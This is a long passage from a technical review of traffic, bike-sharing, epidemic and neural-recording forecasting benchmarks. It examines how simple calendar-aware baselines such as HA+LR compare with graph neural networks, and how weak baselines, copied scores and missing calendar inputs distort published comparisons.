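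These results contradict the original researchers' conclusions about long horizons. Li and colleagues wrote that the advantage of DCRNN becomes more evident as the horizon increases. This is true against their own ARIMA model and regressions, but against HA+LR, DCRNN's relative advantage in MAE shrinks on both datasets. Yu and colleagues attributed the poor long-term forecasts of traditional methods partly to the absence of spatial information. HA+LR uses no spatial information either, and it beat STGCN on all three measures at 45 minutes. The traditional methods in that paper probably did badly because they did not use the time of the week. The linear support vector regression, for example, had an MAE of 4.54 at 45 minutes, compared with 3.45 for HA+LR.

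Urban1 is an exception. HA+LR fell slightly further behind there as the horizon grew, because DDP-GCN's error stayed flat from 30 minutes to an hour. Lee and Rhee also used only 21 weekdays from one month, and 80% of those gives three or four readings for each slot of the week. Having so few readings probably hurts HA+LR most at long horizons.

Rodrigues himself warns that spatial correlations should not be neglected, since they can have a significant effect on the error at short horizons, and says that the effect gradually decreases at longer ones. That fits how queues spread, since a queue two kilometres down the road may arrive within fifteen minutes. He suggests extending HA+LR with a vector autoregression, which also regresses each node on the other nodes' readings, or with a graph network that forecasts the deviations.

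His tables do not isolate this effect, because nonlinearity could also explain the deep models' lead at short horizons. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they removed the connections between detectors from DCRNN and kept about the same number of parameters, the validation error rose considerably. This suggests that information from neighbouring detectors helps their network, although the reduced network still lacked the weekly average that HA+LR uses.

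### Why HA+LR does better on RMSE

PEMS-BAY has the sharpest disagreement between measures. DCRNN had the lower MAE and MAPE at all three horizons, while HA+LR had the lower RMSE at all three. The identity RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors shows what is happening. At one hour:

- DCRNN: 4.74² − 2.07² ≈ 18.2, a standard deviation of about 4.3 mph.
- HA+LR: 4.45² − 2.22² ≈ 14.9, a standard deviation of about 3.9 mph.

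So the misses of DCRNN are smaller on average but more spread out, with more very large ones.

This could easily happen on a highway, where traffic is usually either flowing freely or stuck. Suppose the speed in an hour will be 65 mph with probability 0.8 and 25 mph with probability 0.2. A forecast of 65, the median, has an MAE of 0.2 × 40 = 8 and an RMSE of √(0.2 × 1,600) ≈ 17.9. A forecast of 57, the mean, has an MAE of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 32 = 12.8 and an RMSE of √(0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 1,024) = 16. The median has the lower MAE and the mean has the lower RMSE, even though both forecasts are based on the same probabilities. HA+LR minimises squared error, so its forecasts approximate the mean, while those of most traffic networks approximate the median.

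The training objective is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues trained STGCN on squared error, yet HA+LR still did better against it on RMSE than on MAE at every horizon. However, they trained STGCN only to predict the next five minutes, not to minimise squared error at 45 minutes. Ye and colleagues trained CCRNN directly on RMSE over all twelve steps, and it was still 3% worse than HA+LR on RMSE while matching it on MAE.

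The counts also make the pattern look more general than it is. HA+LR compared better on RMSE than on MAE for the three Californian speed datasets and for the Citi Bike pickups and dropoffs, but it compared better on MAE for Urban1, PEMS04, SZ-taxi and the NYC bike flows. The RMSE advantage may therefore occur mostly with highway speeds.

### HA+LR knows the day of the week

HA+LR uses information that several of the other models lack. Its weekly averages summarize the whole training period. STGCN forecasts from one hour of speeds per detector (twelve readings), and CCRNN from six hours of bike pickups and dropoffs per station (twelve half-hour counts). Neither input includes the time of day or the day of the week, so these networks have to infer the time from the recent data.

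Lee and Rhee had noticed this difference before Rodrigues did. In their results on Urban1, the historical average had an MAE of 3.34 at one hour, compared with 3.73 for DCRNN and 3.80 for STGCN. They explained that the average used weekly speeds while the other methods used only the last hour, and that their data had a strong weekly cycle. They excluded the historical average from one of their comparisons because it used additional inputs. They did not give the networks the same inputs, and listed the influence of periodicity as future work.

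Rodrigues's comparison is therefore not a controlled test of linear regression against graph networks. A network with the same calendar information might well beat HA+LR, and STID is an example of a network that uses this information with little computation. The weekly average was also computed from somewhat more data than the networks were trained on, because it includes the validation days, which add a third to the training data on PEMS04.

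On the other hand, traffic forecasters always know the date, so if a published model ignores the calendar, a comparison that exposes this weakness is fair. The comparison also bears on a conclusion by Ye and colleagues, who took the poor results of a historical average, a tree-based method and an LSTM as a sign that temporal correlations alone are not enough. Their historical average used only the preceding time steps and had an MAE of 3.46, twice that of Rodrigues's weekly average, which matched their network using temporal correlations alone.

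The results indicate that, for several published models, leaving out the weekly pattern lowered accuracy by about as much as the graph and the nonlinear layers raised it. They do not show how much a graph adds to a model that already has the weekly pattern.

### Copied scores

The copied rows deserve less weight than the reruns because the researchers who produced them were usually presenting a rival model. For example, DCRNN beat HA+LR in 14 of 18 comparisons on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, where its developers chose the settings. It lost all 20 comparisons on Urban1, PEMS04 and the two New York bike datasets, where Rodrigues copied scores that other researchers had obtained with it.

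Perhaps DCRNN suits highway speeds better than bike trips or city streets, or perhaps the other researchers tuned it less carefully than its developers had. Rodrigues mentions that it is difficult to tune other people's models thoroughly, yet he relies on these scores to claim that HA+LR outperforms DCRNN and STGCN on several datasets. The same caution applies to the 16 methods that HA+LR beat on PEMS04, because their scores all come from copied rows. A benchmark in which each developer had tuned their own model could produce quite different results.

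It is also unclear how independent the reruns are. For STGCN, DDP-GCN, CCRNN and DCRNN, which account for 38 of the 57 comparisons, the scores in Rodrigues's tables match the published ones to the last digit he prints. Retraining a neural network with a new seed almost never gives identical errors, and the published DDP-GCN scores are averages over five repeats. Rodrigues does not explain the match. He may have used saved model weights in some cases, or printed the published figure once his own run came close enough. Either way, the tables compare HA+LR with the published scores, which is reasonable, but they give no new information about how much those scores vary.

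### Sampling and random variation

The sample is small and Rodrigues selected it alone. He does not give search terms, a list of journals, or the number of papers he rejected, so the share of wins is not a sound estimate for the field. Requiring public code and data probably changes the sample too. Researchers who release their code may be more careful than average, so comparisons without public code may typically be worse, but this is a guess.

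Several of the publications also used datasets that he left out:

- Beijing ring-road speeds and a version of PeMSD7 with 1,026 detectors (STGCN)
- a second district of Seoul (DDP-GCN)
- New York taxi trips (CCRNN)
- a week of Los Angeles loop-detector speeds (T-GCN)

Some of these may not have been public. The New York taxi data would have been an interesting test, because Ye and colleagues report a much larger gain there. CCRNN's RMSE was 27% below that of Graph WaveNet, the next-best model, compared with 14% on the bike data.

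Rodrigues reports a single score for each model and does not report seeds or significance tests. HA+LR always gives the same result on the same data, but a network's error changes from one training run to the next. The difference is below 2% in six of the 57 comparisons, four of which HA+LR won. A different seed could plausibly reverse any of these six results. Variation between runs is unlikely to account for a gap of 18% on METR-LA or 23% on SZ-taxi.

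The short test periods add uncertainty beyond the variation between seeds. The PeMSD7(M) and Seattle test sets each cover five days, and Urban1's covers about four. One unusual day might favour a network that responds to incidents over a method based on a typical week, or the reverse. Yu and colleagues report a significance test with p < 0.01 for STGCN against their own baselines, which is useful evidence about that comparison but does not cover HA+LR.

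Average errors also hide the moments when a complex model might be most useful. Li and colleagues show examples in which DCRNN predicts the start and end of rush hour better than an LSTM, and Lee and Rhee show DDP-GCN predicting abrupt changes an hour ahead. These selected plots are weak evidence, but Rodrigues did not score incidents or sudden changes separately, so his results cannot rule out an advantage in those cases.

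The paper contains at least one clerical error. Rodrigues dates PeMSD7(M) to April–June 2016, while Yu and colleagues describe it as the weekdays of May and June 2012. The 2012 dates must be right, since those two months had 44 weekdays and the split uses 44 days (34 + 5 + 5). The error probably did not affect the scores. Rodrigues's historical average had an MAE of 3.90 on this dataset, close to Yu and colleagues' 4.01, so he seems to have matched the readings to the right times.

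### Publication and a follow-up with Chronos-2

Rodrigues posted the paper as a preprint in March 2022. He presented it in September 2023 at ITSC, an IEEE conference on intelligent transportation systems, according to MLSM, his research group at the Technical University of Denmark. The paper also appears in the conference proceedings.

Three years later, Rodrigues returned to the benchmark with Yanes-Pulido in *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues, 2026). They kept the nine datasets and the HA+LR scores and added Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter transformer already trained on many kinds of time series. They did not train it further on the transport data. They gave it the past week of readings, which is 2,016 values per detector for five-minute data, instead of the hour that STGCN uses.

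Chronos-2 had a lower error than HA+LR in 48 of the 57 comparisons, tied in one and lost in eight. On PEMS04, its MAE of 18.83 was also lower than STG-NCDE's 19.21. Seven of the eight losses were on METR-LA, where its MAE at one hour was 4.72, worse than both HA+LR (4.02) and the plain historical average (4.19). Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues suggest that METR-LA has complex spatial interactions and that explicit information about the road network might help.

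Some of the other scores look surprisingly good. On the NYC bike flows, the RMSE of Chronos-2 was 6.89 one hour ahead and 6.86 three hours ahead, while that of HA+LR rose from 8.72 to 10.04. Forecast errors normally grow with distance, so one that stays flat and far below the competition needs an explanation. The way Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues grouped the test windows may explain this. They let the model share information between series in the same batch, and their windows move forward one step at a time. If a batch contained windows with different starting times, the history in one could include the values that another was supposed to forecast. They do not describe how they formed the batches, so this is only a possibility.

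They also added a tenth dataset, UrbanEV, which records hourly electric-vehicle charging in Shenzhen. Charging presumably follows a daily and weekly routine, so HA+LR would be an obvious baseline. However, they followed the protocol of the dataset's creators, and their UrbanEV tables include persistence but neither the historical average nor HA+LR.

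## Later tests on traffic, bike sharing, epidemics and neural recordings

Four studies from 2026 compared simple and deep-learning forecasts on other kinds of data, and which did better varied by dataset. On road traffic, graph networks had clearly lower errors than linear regressions. On shared bikes in Shanghai, a statistical method with no trained weights matched the best network. On epidemics, neither networks nor regressions reliably beat persistence. On recordings of brain cells, deep networks captured patterns that linear models missed almost entirely.

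### Six traffic datasets

Martin and colleagues ran their tuned regressions and a small LSTM on the six standard traffic datasets. They took the published networks' scores from BasicTS+, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues. Two of those networks use graphs. Graph WaveNet combines convolutions over time with a graph that it partly learns from the data, and D²STGNN separates each detector's own dynamics from the traffic that spreads between detectors. The table gives MAEs averaged over the twelve steps, in mph for the first two datasets and in vehicles per five minutes for the rest.

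| Method | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY | PEMS03 | PEMS04 | PEMS07 | PEMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | 4.10 | 2.25 | 21.60 | 27.79 | 31.54 | 22.42 |
| AR(12) + Fourier terms | 3.75 | 2.07 | 17.08 | 22.01 | 24.52 | 17.90 |
| LSTM | 3.38 | 1.73 | 16.40 | 20.64 | 22.92 | 16.85 |
| STID | 3.12 | 1.56 | 15.33 | 18.35 | 19.61 | 14.21 |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.03 | 1.59 | 14.59 | 18.80 | 20.44 | 14.67 |
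| D²STGNN | 2.88 | 1.52 | 14.63 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 14.10 |

Martin and colleagues put the gap between linear models and graph networks at 15–35%. The regression with Fourier terms fits that range, with an error 17–30% above Graph WaveNet's. Plain AR(12) has an error 35–54% above Graph WaveNet's. Adding the time of day lowers the regression's error by 20–22% on the four flow datasets but by 8–9% on the two speed datasets. That is plausible, because the number of cars follows the daily routine closely, while speeds stay near the limit until a road becomes congested.

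Part of the networks' lead does not depend on the graph. The LSTM receives no data from other detectors and keeps a state of only eight numbers, yet its error is 9–15% above Graph WaveNet's. Martin and colleagues fixed its size so that differences in parameter count would not confound the comparison. A larger, tuned LSTM might well have come closer.

STID also forecasts without current readings from other detectors, and it beats Graph WaveNet on four of the six datasets. Its error is within 1% of D²STGNN's on PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08. On those three datasets, a network can apparently get nearly all of the available improvement over linear regression from nonlinearity, the calendar and each detector's identity. STID's error is 8% higher than D²STGNN's on METR-LA and 5% higher on PEMS03, so current readings from neighbouring detectors may matter more on those two.

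The regressions were also at a disadvantage because, unlike STID and D²STGNN, they do not use the day of the week as an input. Rodrigues's HA+LR, which does, had an MAE of 20.03 on PEMS04, 9% below the regression with Fourier terms and only 7% above Graph WaveNet. The table also reports only MAE, the measure on which least-squares methods tend to do worst. The true gap between a good linear method and a graph network on these data is therefore probably smaller than 15–35%, but nothing here suggests that it would disappear.

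### How BasicTS+ standardised the network scores

Shao and colleagues built BasicTS+ because published scores for the same network differed. Nine papers had reported MAEs from 19.36 to 28.15 for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04, under the usual protocol of predicting twelve time steps from the previous twelve. Shao and colleagues reran it and got 18.80, 33% below the worst published figure. For DCRNN, published MAEs ranged from 21.22 to 24.70, and their rerun gave 19.66. Five of the nine papers give identical Graph WaveNet errors on all three measures, so they presumably copied them from one source.

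The original code for both networks is public, so Shao and colleagues blamed the way other researchers had processed the data, configured training and computed the errors. BasicTS+ puts every model through one pipeline that standardises all three steps, and it covers more than 45 models and 20 datasets. It also reports errors in the original units. Papers on long-range forecasting often report errors on normalised data, which can make the errors look tiny. On ETTh1, a dataset from electricity transformers, the model PatchTST has a normalised MAE of 0.426, but its errors add up to 34% of the true values.

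Whether a linear model beats Graph WaveNet can depend on which paper's Graph WaveNet score is used. The regression with Fourier terms has an MAE of 22.01 on PEMS04, which is lower than Graph WaveNet's in eight of the nine papers. The same is true on PEMS08. A researcher who copied the score from one of those eight papers would have concluded that linear regression beats the network, although a careful run of Graph WaveNet has a much lower error.

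STID and D²STGNN, which lead most columns of the BasicTS+ table, come from the same research group as the benchmark. The group may know how to tune its own models better than other people's.

The simple baselines in Shao and colleagues' original STID paper were weaker than those of Martin and colleagues. The STID paper's linear method, a vector autoregression, had an MAE of 23.51 on PEMS04, 37.06 on PEMS07 and 22.07 on PEMS08, higher in each case than that of the regression with Fourier terms. On PEMS07, its error was also higher than that of plain AR(12). It probably overfitted, because each forecast uses the readings of all 883 detectors and so needs 883 weights for every past step. The STID paper's LSTM had an MAE of 21.31 on PEMS08, compared with 16.85 for the eight-number LSTM.

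STID's speed advantage is less open to dispute. STID took 14 seconds to make one pass over the PEMS07 training data, compared with 171 seconds for Graph WaveNet and 511 for DCRNN on the same type of graphics card.

More data might increase the lead of deep models, since two months of traffic is little to train a large network on. *LargeST* (2023) uses all of 2019 in its experiments, which gives about 52 readings for each slot of the week, compared with about eight in PEMS04. It averages the readings over 15 minutes, so twelve steps reach three hours ahead. However, its two simplest baselines are persistence, which is weak for traffic three hours ahead, and an LSTM. The comparison can show whether graph networks beat an LSTM on thousands of detectors, but not whether they beat a regression that includes the weekly pattern.

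### Chickenpox cases, deliveries and page views

Martin and colleagues also tested the methods on three small datasets that researchers often use for graph networks. Chickenpox has 522 weeks of cases in 20 regions, PedalMe has 36 weeks of bicycle deliveries in 15 areas, and WikiMaths has 731 days of visits to 1,068 Wikipedia pages on mathematics. All methods forecast one step ahead, from four past weeks for the first two datasets and eight past days for the third. The last 10% of each dataset is the test set. The table gives mean squared errors on standardised data, which are week-to-week changes for Chickenpox and PedalMe.

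| Method | Chickenpox | PedalMe | WikiMaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.827 | 1.676 | 0.479 |
| ARIMA + Fourier terms | 0.728 | 1.556 | 0.470 |
| LSTM | 0.825 | 1.405 | 0.504 |
| GConvGRU (graph network) | 0.779 | 1.372 | 0.443 |
| Graph WaveNet | 0.799 | 1.424 | 0.431 |
| TDE-GNN (graph network) | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.565 |

On Chickenpox, ARIMA with yearly Fourier terms had an error 7% below that of the best graph network, but without those terms its error was 6% above. Chickenpox is seasonal, and four weeks of cases are not enough to tell the time of year, so a method that is given the date has an advantage. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the graph networks lacked this information. TDE-GNN did have Fourier features, though, and its error was still higher than that of ARIMA with Fourier terms. ARIMA's 7% lead is much larger than the variation between the ten training runs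 of each network, but the test set covers only one year and therefore one season.

On WikiMaths, Graph WaveNet had the lowest error, and the seasonal ARIMA's error was 9% higher. The networks' input window includes the same weekday in the previous week, so they receive nearly all the information the ARIMA model uses. Even so, ARIMA beat the LSTM and TDE-GNN.

PedalMe is too small to support a ranking of the methods. Its test set covers three or four weeks, which is at most 60 numbers. TDE-GNN's error is about half that of every other method, but this could reflect either a real pattern or chance over so few weeks.

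Martin and colleagues also looked for properties of the data that predict when graph networks win. In all nine datasets, a node's value correlates more strongly with its own past than with its neighbours' past. The networks' lead tended to be larger where these correlations were strong and smaller where they varied a lot between nodes. A regression on four such statistics explained 83% of the variation in the lead, or 59% after adjusting for the number of predictors. With so few datasets, this result is best treated as a hypothesis. Shao and colleagues propose instead that graph methods help only where nodes with similar recent readings often go on to behave differently.

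### Shared bikes around Shanghai metro stations

*Do Operators Need Deep Learning to Forecast Shared-Bike Demand Around Metro Stations?* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many shared bikes people will pick up and drop off near 342 metro stations in the next hour. The data cover 20 days in December 2022. The average station has only 1.9 pickups and 1.9 drop-offs an hour, and 41% of the hourly pickup counts are zero.

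Their statistical method builds a forecast in three steps:

1. Average the past counts for the same hour on the same type of day (weekday or weekend), giving recent days more weight.
2. Pull each station's daily profile towards the shape that all stations share. With three days' worth of data, a station that expects 20 trips in an hour keeps 86% of its own value, and one that expects 0.2 trips keeps only 6%.
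3. Multiply by the ratio of recent trips to the trips that the profile predicted, using the past day and the past three hours.

If the profile gives 12 pickups for the next hour and recent demand has been 70% of normal, the forecast is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4. The method resembles HA+LR but uses a multiplier instead of a regression on deviations. It has five settings to tune and runs in under a minute, including tuning. A further step adds prediction intervals without changing the forecast.

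The paper compared the statistical method with an LSTM and two graph networks, which did slightly worse than the LSTM. At the 309 stations with enough trips to evaluate, the statistical method had an MAE of 1.068 pickups and the LSTM had 1.072. The LSTM also used metro passenger counts, which the statistical method did not. Over all 342 stations, the networks' errors were 12–17% below that of the historical average, the best naive forecast for pickups. If the paper had included only naive baselines, it could have reported a gain of up to 17% for deep learning.

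The LSTM and the statistical method tie on MAE, but the LSTM's forecasts add up to only 76% of the actual pickups, compared with 96% for the statistical method. This difference matters to a bike operator because forecasts that are too low can leave stations without bikes. Underprediction can lower MAE when counts are small and skewed. For example, if a station has 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 pickups in five similar hours, always forecasting the mean of 1 gives an MAE of 1.2, while always forecasting 0 gives an MAE of 1.0. On RMSE, the statistical method was 7% better than the LSTM.

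Pang and colleagues then compared their method with the published scores of CoGCLSTM, a graph network that some of them had developed using the same raw data. They rebuilt the dataset under that paper's rules, with a wider area around each station and a test period from 29 December to 1 January. The table gives the total prediction error as a percentage of all pickups.

| Method | 15-minute counts | 30-minute counts | 60-minute counts |
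|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as published | 50.4% | 46.8% | 44.2% |
| Historical average, recomputed | 42.9% | 37.4% | 34.0% |
| Same time on the previous day | 40.8% | 32.2% | 26.1% |
| CoGCLSTM, as published | 34.2% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| Statistical method | 28.6% | 22.1% | 18.2% |

The statistical method's error is 16%, 28% and 41% below CoGCLSTM's. For hourly counts, repeating the previous day's values also gives a lower error than CoGCLSTM. Percentage errors should be lower for hourly counts than for 15-minute counts, because random variation partly cancels out over the longer interval. CoGCLSTM's error is barely lower for hourly counts, which suggests that the model missed a regular pattern.

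Pang and colleagues did not rerun CoGCLSTM, and their rebuilt dataset has 336 stations instead of 388. These differences seem unlikely to explain the 41% gap, because the two versions of the dataset have similar average counts and the network had additional inputs such as the weather. They could explain part of the 16% gap.

The period was very unusual because a wave of COVID-19 hit Shanghai after China relaxed its controls. Daily bike records fell by three quarters in twelve days, to 0.3 million on 24 December. A method with an explicit step for recent demand predicts much better during such a collapse than a long average does. For the city's total pickups, the historical average had an error of 221 pickups an hour, compared with 61 for the best network and 50 for the statistical method. The network and the statistical method did not differ significantly over the 105 test hours.

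The networks also had only 12 to 16 days of training data, or 216 to 288 hourly steps, compared with about 24,000 steps in METR-LA. The study is good evidence that an operator with three weeks of data does not need a deep network, but it provides little evidence about operators with three years of data.

### Epidemics

Disease data are short and irregular, and networks did much worse on them than on traffic. *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested 11 spatio-temporal networks on 11 datasets of cases, doctor visits, hospital admissions and deaths. Most of the datasets concern COVID-19 in American states. Three methods forecast each region using only its own past: persistence, an ARIMA model and DLinear, which splits a series into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear layer to each. The ARIMA model is only an AR(1), so persistence and DLinear are the more serious baselines.

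The protocol imitates a health agency that updates its model regularly. Every eight steps, the researchers retrained each model from scratch on the latest 100 observations, using 80 to fit the weights and 20 for validation. The model then made forecasts from each of the next eight dates, using the twelve most recent observations. Forecasts extended from one to 28 days ahead for daily data and from one to four weeks ahead for weekly data.

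Every method, including ARIMA and DLinear, beat persistence in fewer than half of its forecasts. Almost all also had a higher RMSE than persistence. For American COVID-19 cases a week ahead, persistence scored 0.792, DLinear 0.812 and the best graph network 0.859. Splitting the country into 295 hospital regions instead of 51 states did not help the graph networks beat persistence.

Lyu and colleagues marked the periods of rapid growth in each region and scored them separately. All but two methods still did significantly worse than persistence in these periods, even though persistence should be easiest to beat during an outbreak, when cases climb and the last value is soon too low. The models strongly underpredicted outbreaks and slightly overpredicted at other times. During a month-long outbreak in Missouri, for example, several forecast only a small increase and others reacted only near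 the end.

Some features of the data help persistence. At least three of the daily datasets contain seven-day averages, so consecutive values share six of their seven days and differ little. Many values are also zero, including 52% of the Australian case counts. When one zero follows another, persistence is exactly right and no method can beat it, which lowers every win rate. Leaving out zeros and outliers reduced the RMSE of many methods by 10–25% relative to persistence, but did not give the graph networks an advantage over the single-region methods.

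COVID-19 also dominates the averages. In a supplementary breakdown, the networks' error was 1.82 times that of persistence on the COVID-era data, but 0.87 times on influenza-like illness and 0.80 times on hospital admissions for RSV, a respiratory virus. The single-region methods had lower errors in all three groups, at 1.16, 0.76 and 0.73 times that of persistence.

A history of 100 observations may be too short for neural networks. Lyu and colleagues checked this by repeating the test with 200 observations on five datasets, two of them from outside the original eleven. They give the RMSE of the best method for each:

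| Dataset | Best method | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases | DLinear | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| US influenza-like illness | STGCN (graph network) | 0.824 | 0.811 |
| US COVID-19 admissions | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian COVID-19 cases | Persistence | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| US RSV admissions | Network without a graph | 0.687 | 0.711 |

On each dataset, the method that performed best with the shorter history also performed best with the longer one, and a graph network was best only on influenza. This is weak evidence that the shorter history did not put the neural networks at a disadvantage. The table omits the other methods' results, so it does not show whether the networks came closer to the best method with more data. The researchers also kept the settings they had chosen for the shorter history, and 200 observations is still very few for a neural network.

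How much this matters depends on the disease. The protocol is realistic for a new epidemic, since only a hundred daily observations exist after a hundred days. The influenza dataset spans ten years, but the protocol leaves most of it unused. A hundred weeks include at most two flu seasons, and a model given only the last twelve weeks as input has no access to the value from a year earlier. Repeating the value from 52 weeks earlier gave an RMSE of 0.82 on influenza, compared with 1.08 for persistence. Persistence is therefore not the best naive forecast for seasonal diseases, and a network trained on all ten years could do better than these results suggest.

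### Neural recordings and weather

Deep models did far better than simple methods on recordings from mouse brains. In *SpikeProphecy*, Minnick, Geng and colleagues (2026) used probes that record hundreds of neurons at once and counted each neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, in 50-millisecond steps. Each method forecasts every neuron's next count from the last ten steps. The main comparison covers 27,212 neurons in 39 sessions.

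The main measure is the correlation between forecast and actual counts, averaged over neurons with more weight on those whose activity varies most. The table also gives the correlation for the total activity of all neurons in a session. Mamba, the best of the seven deep models, is a recent type of recurrent network.

| Method | Weighted correlation | Correlation for total activity | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
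| Mamba | 0.500 | 0.756 | 0.283 |
| LSTM | 0.441 | 0.702 | 0.298 |
| Spiking network | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Regression on all neurons | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.813 |
| Regression on the neuron's own past | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.253 |
| Persistence | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.260 |

All seven deep models have correlations between 0.43 and 0.50, while those of the linear models and persistence are close to zero. But persistence and the regression on a neuron's own past have lower MAE than every network. Most 50-millisecond steps contain no spikes, so forecasts of zero score well on MAE, as they do for the bike counts. Minnick and colleagues trained the networks to forecast rates, so correlation is the more sensible measure here.

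The weighting overstates how well the networks perform on a typical neuron. Without it, Mamba's average correlation is about 0.15, still more than five times the 0.027 of the tuned regression on all neurons. These scores come from the validation part of each recording rather than the test part, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In one representative session, the linear regression on a neuron's own past had a correlation of about 0.17 on the training data but close to zero on later data. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the fall, because the model has only about ten weights per neuron and the recording lasts roughly two hours. Minnick and colleagues suggest that firing patterns change during a session, but the networks coped with the same changes. The regression on all neurons has a different problem, which is too many inputs, about 7,000 per neuron. The paper does not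 include a natural compromise, a regression on the neuron's own past and the recent total activity, which the networks forecast well. Such a baseline might narrow the gap with the networks, but it would have to do far better than the other regressions to close it.

Weather forecasting provides further evidence for deep models. According to Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, graph networks now forecast global weather about as well as the numerical systems that weather services run. Those systems simulate the physics of the atmosphere, and forecasters have refined them for decades, so they are much harder to match than a historical average or an untuned ARIMA model. The task also suits a graph because wind carries heat and moisture, so tomorrow's weather in a city depends heavily on current conditions hundreds of kilometres away.

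## How a baseline ends up weak

Researchers can weaken a baseline without meaning to by giving it too little history, leaving out the date, copying an old score or tuning it less than their own model. A results table usually shows only a method's name and its error, so readers can easily miss these choices.

### Too little history

Methods that count or average past events are unreliable when there are few events. Suppose one road segment has a crash once a year on average, another has one every five years, and crashes happen independently. In 90% of months neither segment has a crash, so one month of records is usually not enough to tell them apart. The probability that the more dangerous segment has the higher count is 8% after one month, 56% after a year and 93% after five years.

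Patel (2026), in *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, measured how much a baseline's score depends on its lookback, the period of past data it uses. The baseline ranks road segments in three London boroughs by their number of past crashes. Its score is the share of each day's crashes that fall on the top-ranked 20% of segments, so a random ranking scores about 20%. Changing only the lookback moved the score from 22.71% to 83.94%. The score levels off after about seven years of data.

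| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Crash count, about eight years | 83.94% |
| Crash count, adjusted towards the level expected for similar roads | 83.84% |
| Crash count, five years | 80.99% |
| Patel's graph network | 80.08% |
| STZITD-GNN, an earlier graph network, retrained | 66.57% |

With five years of history, the crash count and Patel's network each did better in nine of the 18 test periods, and the 0.9-point difference between them is not significant. STZITD-GNN did worse than the eight-year count in all 18, although it received the same long history. Its score varied so much between seeds that some of its training runs must have failed.

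The 2024 STZITD-GNN paper reported a very different result. Its network scored 72.60% in the same boroughs and its historical average scored 44.96%, a gap of 28 points. Its data covered a single year, so the average could use at most one year of records. On Patel's data, the crash count scores about 45% with one year of records and about 73% with three, so two more years might have closed the whole gap. Patel calls this match indicative only, because the two studies used different years and Patel's data contain more zeros, for reasons that remain unclear.

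Patel repeated the test on 458,282 crashes in Delaware and found a much smaller effect. Extending the lookback from one month to ten years raised the score from 87.75% to 93.04%. The effect was larger with stricter cutoffs, where the best lookback raised the share of crashes on the top 5% of segments from 46% to 65%, and on the top 1% from 16% to 31%.

Patel could not explain why a single month works so well in Delaware, but how the ranking breaks ties may be part of the reason. In a typical month, 97.6% of the segments have no crash. The top 5% therefore includes every segment that had one, and it catches 46% of later crashes. The next 15% of segments all have a count of zero, yet they catch another 42%. With ties broken at random, they would catch less than 10%. The order of the tied segments is probably related to crash risk, for example because the data file lists crash-prone segments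 first. If so, the one-month score is too high and the 5-point effect is too small. In the top 1%, where no segment has a count of zero, the longer lookback nearly doubled the score.

Road-safety engineers normally use three to five years of crash records because shorter counts are too noisy. Researchers with a one-year dataset can fairly say that they gave the baseline all the history they had, but longer British records are publicly available. Patel recommends giving the baseline at least as much history as the network. Where longer records exist, reporting the baseline's results at several lookbacks takes almost no extra work.

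### No time of day or day of the week

A baseline may also lack the calendar. On PEMS04, the graph network D²STGNN has an MAE of 18.32 vehicles per five minutes. Its improvement depends heavily on what the baseline knows about the time:

| Baseline | Information used | MAE | Improvement by D²STGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(12) | last hour | 27.79 | 34% |
| AR(12) + daily Fourier terms | last hour, time of day | 22.01 | 17% |
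| HA+LR | last hour, time of day, day of the week | 20.03 | 9% |

D²STGNN's forecasts are the same in every row. The figures come from three codebases. Shao and colleagues ran D²STGNN, Martin and colleagues ran the two regressions, and Rodrigues ran HA+LR. Differences in data preparation or scoring could shift the percentages somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for a fall from 34% to 9%. D²STGNN receives the time of day and the day of the week, so HA+LR's inputs are the closest match.

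Restricting a regression to the last twelve readings is reasonable when testing how much a method can learn from the last hour alone, but then the network must not use calendar information either.

Leaving out calendar inputs can also weaken deep baselines. Moretti and colleagues tested several models with and without these inputs on four common datasets, forecasting 96 steps ahead. In their original versions, the transformer iTransformer uses calendar inputs and PatchTST does not. On Solar, a dataset of the output of 137 solar plants, the original iTransformer had a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.197, 12% lower than the original PatchTST's 0.225. With calendar inputs, PatchTST's error fell to 0.196, which eliminated iTransformer's lead. The inputs made less difference on the other datasets, and on Weather, a set of meteorological measurements, they slightly raised the error of the linear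 model DLinear.

In 2023, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, questioned whether transformers suited long-term forecasting. Their simple linear models, including DLinear, beat the transformers then available. Researchers now widely use DLinear as a baseline, though later transformers have overtaken it on many datasets.

Shao and colleagues argue that Zeng and colleagues chose datasets without stable patterns. Shao's group tested forecasts 336 steps (28 hours) ahead on PEMS04, which has a very regular pattern. DLinear had an MAE of 37.51, compared with 26.89 for the best of three older transformers. Shao's group attributes DLinear's higher error to the limited capacity of linear models.

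Missing information probably explains much of DLinear's high error. Rodrigues's historical average, which is even simpler than DLinear, had an MAE of 26.26 on PEMS04, and its error does not grow with the horizon. The two results again come from different codebases, but a gap of 11 vehicles is large. DLinear received at most 720 readings, or 60 hours, and no calendar information. On a Friday evening, the last 60 hours go back only to Wednesday, so nothing in the input indicates that the next day is a Saturday.

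### Misleading names

A baseline can be weak because it is a very limited version of a well-known method. While rerunning published models, Rodrigues found that some baselines labelled "ARIMA" were ARIMA(1,0,0) models, which forecast from a single past reading. If a detector counts 90 vehicles, such a model makes the same forecast whether traffic has risen from 84 or fallen from 96.

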